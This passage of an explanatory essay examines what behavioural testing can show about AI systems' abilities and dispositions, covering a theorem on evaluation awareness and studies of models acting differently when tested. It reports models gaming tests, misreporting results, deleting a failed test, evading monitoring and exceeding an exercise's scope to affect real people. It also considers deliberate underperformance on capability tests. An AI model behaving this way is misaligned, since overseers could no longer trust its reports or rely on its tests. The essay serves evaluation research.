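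The proof doesn't cover the learner or any faults in the computer that runs the program. If someone later asks the model for 68 + 57 and it answers without running the program, it computes the answer with its weights, perhaps by combining a rough estimate and a last digit. Even with the program available, a model may not use it, or may miscopy the result, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did. Writing a correct program is good evidence that a model can state the rule for addition, but to rely on the proof for a particular sum, a tester has to make sure that the program produced the answer.

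## What behavioural evaluation of AI systems can support

A proof checker needs an exact statement of what a program should do. Such a statement is easy to write for addition, but nobody has written one for "can carry out a research project" or "doesn't mislead its users". To judge qualities like these, companies and outside testers rely largely on *behavioural evaluation*, judging a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs. They use the results to support claims about what a system can do, what it can't do and how it is disposed to behave, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

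### Can, can't and would

One success shows that a system can do a task, provided that it really did the task and luck doesn't explain the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model completed some that no public model METR had evaluated before had completed, so it can do those tasks, however often it failed at others. Luck is a poor explanation for success at long tasks. A June progress report from METR (2026) describes a benchmark for AI *agents*, which are models that carry out many steps on a computer. Current agents can recreate some complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks.

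Success on a task supports a claim about that task only. A model that answers "12" when asked for 5 + 7 can do that sum, but it may be following Kripke's rule "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

Failures can't establish inability in the same way, because another prompt might have succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, failed most multi-step procedures unless it could write down its working. Even if 299 randomly chosen prompts all fail, the error-rate formula excludes only success rates of 1% or more. A lower rate can still matter, because someone who can recognise a right answer needs only one success. At a success rate of 0.9%, 500 attempts will produce at least one success about 99% of the time.

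METR's 38 tasks therefore showed some of what Mythos 5 could do but did not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR says it would need more hard tasks to establish one by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

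A claim that a model lacks an ability can also rest partly on reports of how people have used it. Anthropic had argued that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of a survey about the model's use. In a May review, METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate, partly because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is informative if many people had tried and a success would have become public, but no test of the model can confirm those assumptions.

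Good conduct on tests doesn't by itself show good conduct elsewhere. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered an easy way to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, and suspected that the runs marked as cheating had been marked wrongly. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers used in its own solutions. In another benchmark, it cheated on a task with an accidental flaw. These quick experiments, whose results peralice calls tentative, suggested that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak marking about as much as Opus 5.5, although it had cheated about a third as often on the first set of tasks.

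A single instance of bad conduct on a test can refute a general claim about an AI system, just as one wrong sum can refute the claim that a pupil always adds correctly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This refutes the claim that the model never does such things, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it does them. If the runs were independent, the result is consistent with any rate from about 11% to 35%. That range applies only to this exercise, in which the model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

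Claims about dispositions are the hardest to support. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on benchmarks of good conduct, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

### A theorem about tests that a learner can recognise

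A pupil who knows he is being examined may take more care than usual. Similarly, an AI system shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines this precisely and proves a theorem about what tests can reveal about a system's *alignment*, which is roughly whether it meets the intended standards of behaviour everywhere.

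An *evaluation regime*, E, is a finite testing procedure that fixes a finite set of histories the tester can observe. A history is the record of an exchange, with each input followed by the system's action. A *hypothesis* specifies how the system behaves after every possible history, tested or not, so it serves as the rule. It may let the system's actions depend on a signal, Z, as well as on the history.

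The system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries some information about the regime, which Santos-Grueiro writes as I(Z; E) > 0. This quantity, called *mutual information*, is zero only if seeing the signal never changes the odds that a test is under way. The system doesn't have to think "this is a test". A habit that depends on how testers usually format their questions would be enough. (Other writers use the term for recognising a test, whether or not the recognition changes anything.)

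Two hypotheses are *indistinguishable* under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour only on the finite set of histories in E.
- Some of the possible hypotheses let behaviour depend on the signal.
- Two different hypotheses, A and B, agree on every history in E and disagree on some history outside it.

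A and B are therefore indistinguishable under E, so no test that uses this procedure can show from behaviour alone that the system follows A.

To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes down the probability of seeing a particular history during the test. For a given value of the signal, it is the product, over all the steps, of

(probability that the tester gives this input) × (probability that the system responds with this action).

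A history's overall probability is found by averaging over the values the signal takes during tests. The tester's procedure determines the inputs and how often each signal occurs, so these are the same for A and B. A and B agree throughout the test, whatever the signal, so the probabilities of their actions are also the same. Every history therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, as does every score or verdict the tester calculates from the histories. This means no verdict can do better than chance at telling A from B.

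### How much of this is due to awareness

The proof relies on A and B agreeing during the test, and it would work equally well if both ignored every sign of testing. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs exist because testing is finite, unless something else fixes how the system behaves on untested histories. To this extent the theorem is ordinary underdetermination, applied to conversations instead of sums. The usual remedy is to restrict the set of hypotheses, and Santos-Grueiro notes that a sufficient restriction, such as to systems that can't represent context, could make identification possible again.

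Even a simulation in the same paper, meant to illustrate awareness, can be read this way. Agents have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, but in later use they appear only half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in later use |
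|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the short cut when guardrails are few | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Running 100,000 trials of each agent did not reveal the difference between them. But a tester who thought of removing the guardrails would have found it almost at once, just as a teacher who thinks of quus can check for it by asking the student for 68 + 57.

A model's ability to recognise tests creates a further problem when the tester can't make test questions look exactly like real requests. Each request is then strictly two cases, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and she can only try the first. She could test every request users will ever make and still not know how the model will answer them in real use. Harder or stranger questions don't help, and neither does random sampling. If a model misbehaves on 5% of real requests but never when it detects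 a test, it will pass 299 random tests, or 299,000, because its error rate in tests is zero.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model that behaved one way when told it was being tested and another way when told it was in use. This proves that such learners can exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

The paper also gives an upper limit on the gap between tests and use. Let R stand for whether the system is in a test or in real use, with each equally likely. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

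√(2 × I(Z; R)),

where Z is now everything the system can observe. The reason is that the system's actions can't carry more information about where it is than its observations do. If the observations carry 0.005 units of information (using natural logarithms), the limit is √0.01, or ten percentage points.

A simpler version of the argument may be easier to apply. Suppose half of a set of transcripts come from tests and half from real use, and the best possible judge, seeing everything the model saw, can identify their origin only 55% of the time. Then the rate of any behaviour in real use can exceed its rate in tests by at most ten percentage points. This gives testers a good reason to make tests realistic. But ten points is a lot for a dangerous action, since a model that never took it in tests could still take it in one real case in ten. And if a tester's own program gets only 55% right,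 she hasn't shown that no judge could do better, so the ten-point limit may not hold.

### How often models respond to signs of a test

The theorem does not establish how likely a given model is to behave differently in tests. Measurements can change our estimate of that likelihood, and several in late 2026 suggested that models' awareness of being tested affected what they did.

Anthropic measures awareness in its audits, which put a model through many test scenarios. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from the company's system card, the report it publishes with a new model:

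| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

According to cheema, the system card is unclear about how common test awareness was, and Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how it changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a serious gap because the 43% figure is consistent with the model behaving either much better or slightly worse because it suspected a test. The percentage also depends on how realistic the scenarios were, so it can't be assumed to hold for another set of tests.

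Changing only the sign that the model is being tested, while keeping the task the same, gives more direct evidence. In one of the tasks on which Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who saw only the runs with the sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate without it by a factor of about five. But the experiment covered only one task, and peralice chose the wording change that seemed most likely to be revealing.

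*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. During each long task, the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did *worse* in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of the test's purpose.

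Merely telling an agent that someone was evaluating it made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved the rate substantially in the other. This may help to explain peralice's result, since a sentence about measuring "agent behaviour" hints at the test's purpose as well as announcing the test. However, the two studies used different companies' models, which may account for the difference.

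These results suggest that awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. A model can also look worse than it is if it misunderstands what the tester wants.

It can be hard to tell from test scores whether a model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been aware of the evaluation. Both explanations predict good conduct in tests, but they differ on how a model would behave when it sees no sign of a test.

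### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies also have to combine such evidence into a judgement about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes several claims about *misalignment*, meaning tendencies in a model that conflict with what its developers intended. It claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. To support the second claim, which is about disposition rather than ability, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, what it has learned from deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models and its assessment of their alignment. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

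In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

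The evidence could not rule out misalignment itself. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

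Evidence of limited ability can be more reassuring than evidence of good conduct, even though no number of failures can prove that a model is unable to do something. A catastrophe would probably require a long series of difficult actions. If a model managed each of ten necessary steps 80% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete all ten only about 11% of the time. People also work hard to get models to succeed at difficult tasks, so they are likely to discover an important ability, whereas a disposition to do harm in rare circumstances might stay hidden until those circumstances arose. The argument from ability assumes that the models were trying to succeed. A model that recognised a test of its abilities could fail on purpose, and its failures would then be poor evidence of what it could do.

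This reassurance also weakens as models improve. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR relied on Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities and thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's propensities. By June 2026, METR's hardest tasks could no longer establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

In November, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report about models that automate research, with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If later models are clearly capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument that risk is low will have to rely much more on the same kind of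 evidence about their conduct.

### Evidence from outside the test

Testing is still useful, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude otherwise. Tests can find faults and put an upper bound on how often a system misbehaves in a stated range of situations. For instance, a company might claim that its model misreports its results in fewer than one in 100 coding sessions of a certain type. A random sample of sessions could support this claim if they look real to the model, for example because they continue real conversations.

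Testers can also state the assumptions behind a conclusion and check some of them. To check the assumption that a model behaves the same with and without signs of a test, they can vary the signs, as peralice did, or compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A large difference refutes the assumption. Finding no difference leaves it untested for any signs the testers didn't think to vary. The check is still worth making, because a failure would be a definite reason to distrust the model's other results.

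Evidence from real use avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to assume that agents' conduct in tests would carry over. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of them and severe attempts to evade monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it had failed to convert. The percentages may not apply to other agents or users, and they leave out any misconduct that the researchers' methods missed.

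Searching old records has the same weakness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. It later found that the scan had missed some relevant transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident.

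Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that passed the filter. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier scan provided, but the filter could have missed incidents in the 98% of transcripts it removed. The search also can't show how the models will behave in situations that have never arisen.

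Access to a model's internals can add evidence that its answers don't contain. Two systems may act alike throughout a test but compute their actions differently, and Santos-Grueiro points out that a record of their internal activity could then tell them apart. The paper doesn't claim that present methods can guarantee alignment. Anthropic's awareness scores already use such records and can show that a model treated a scenario as a test even if it never said so. To find out what the model would have done otherwise, researchers would have to rerun the scenario with that internal activity suppressed or whatever prompted it removed.
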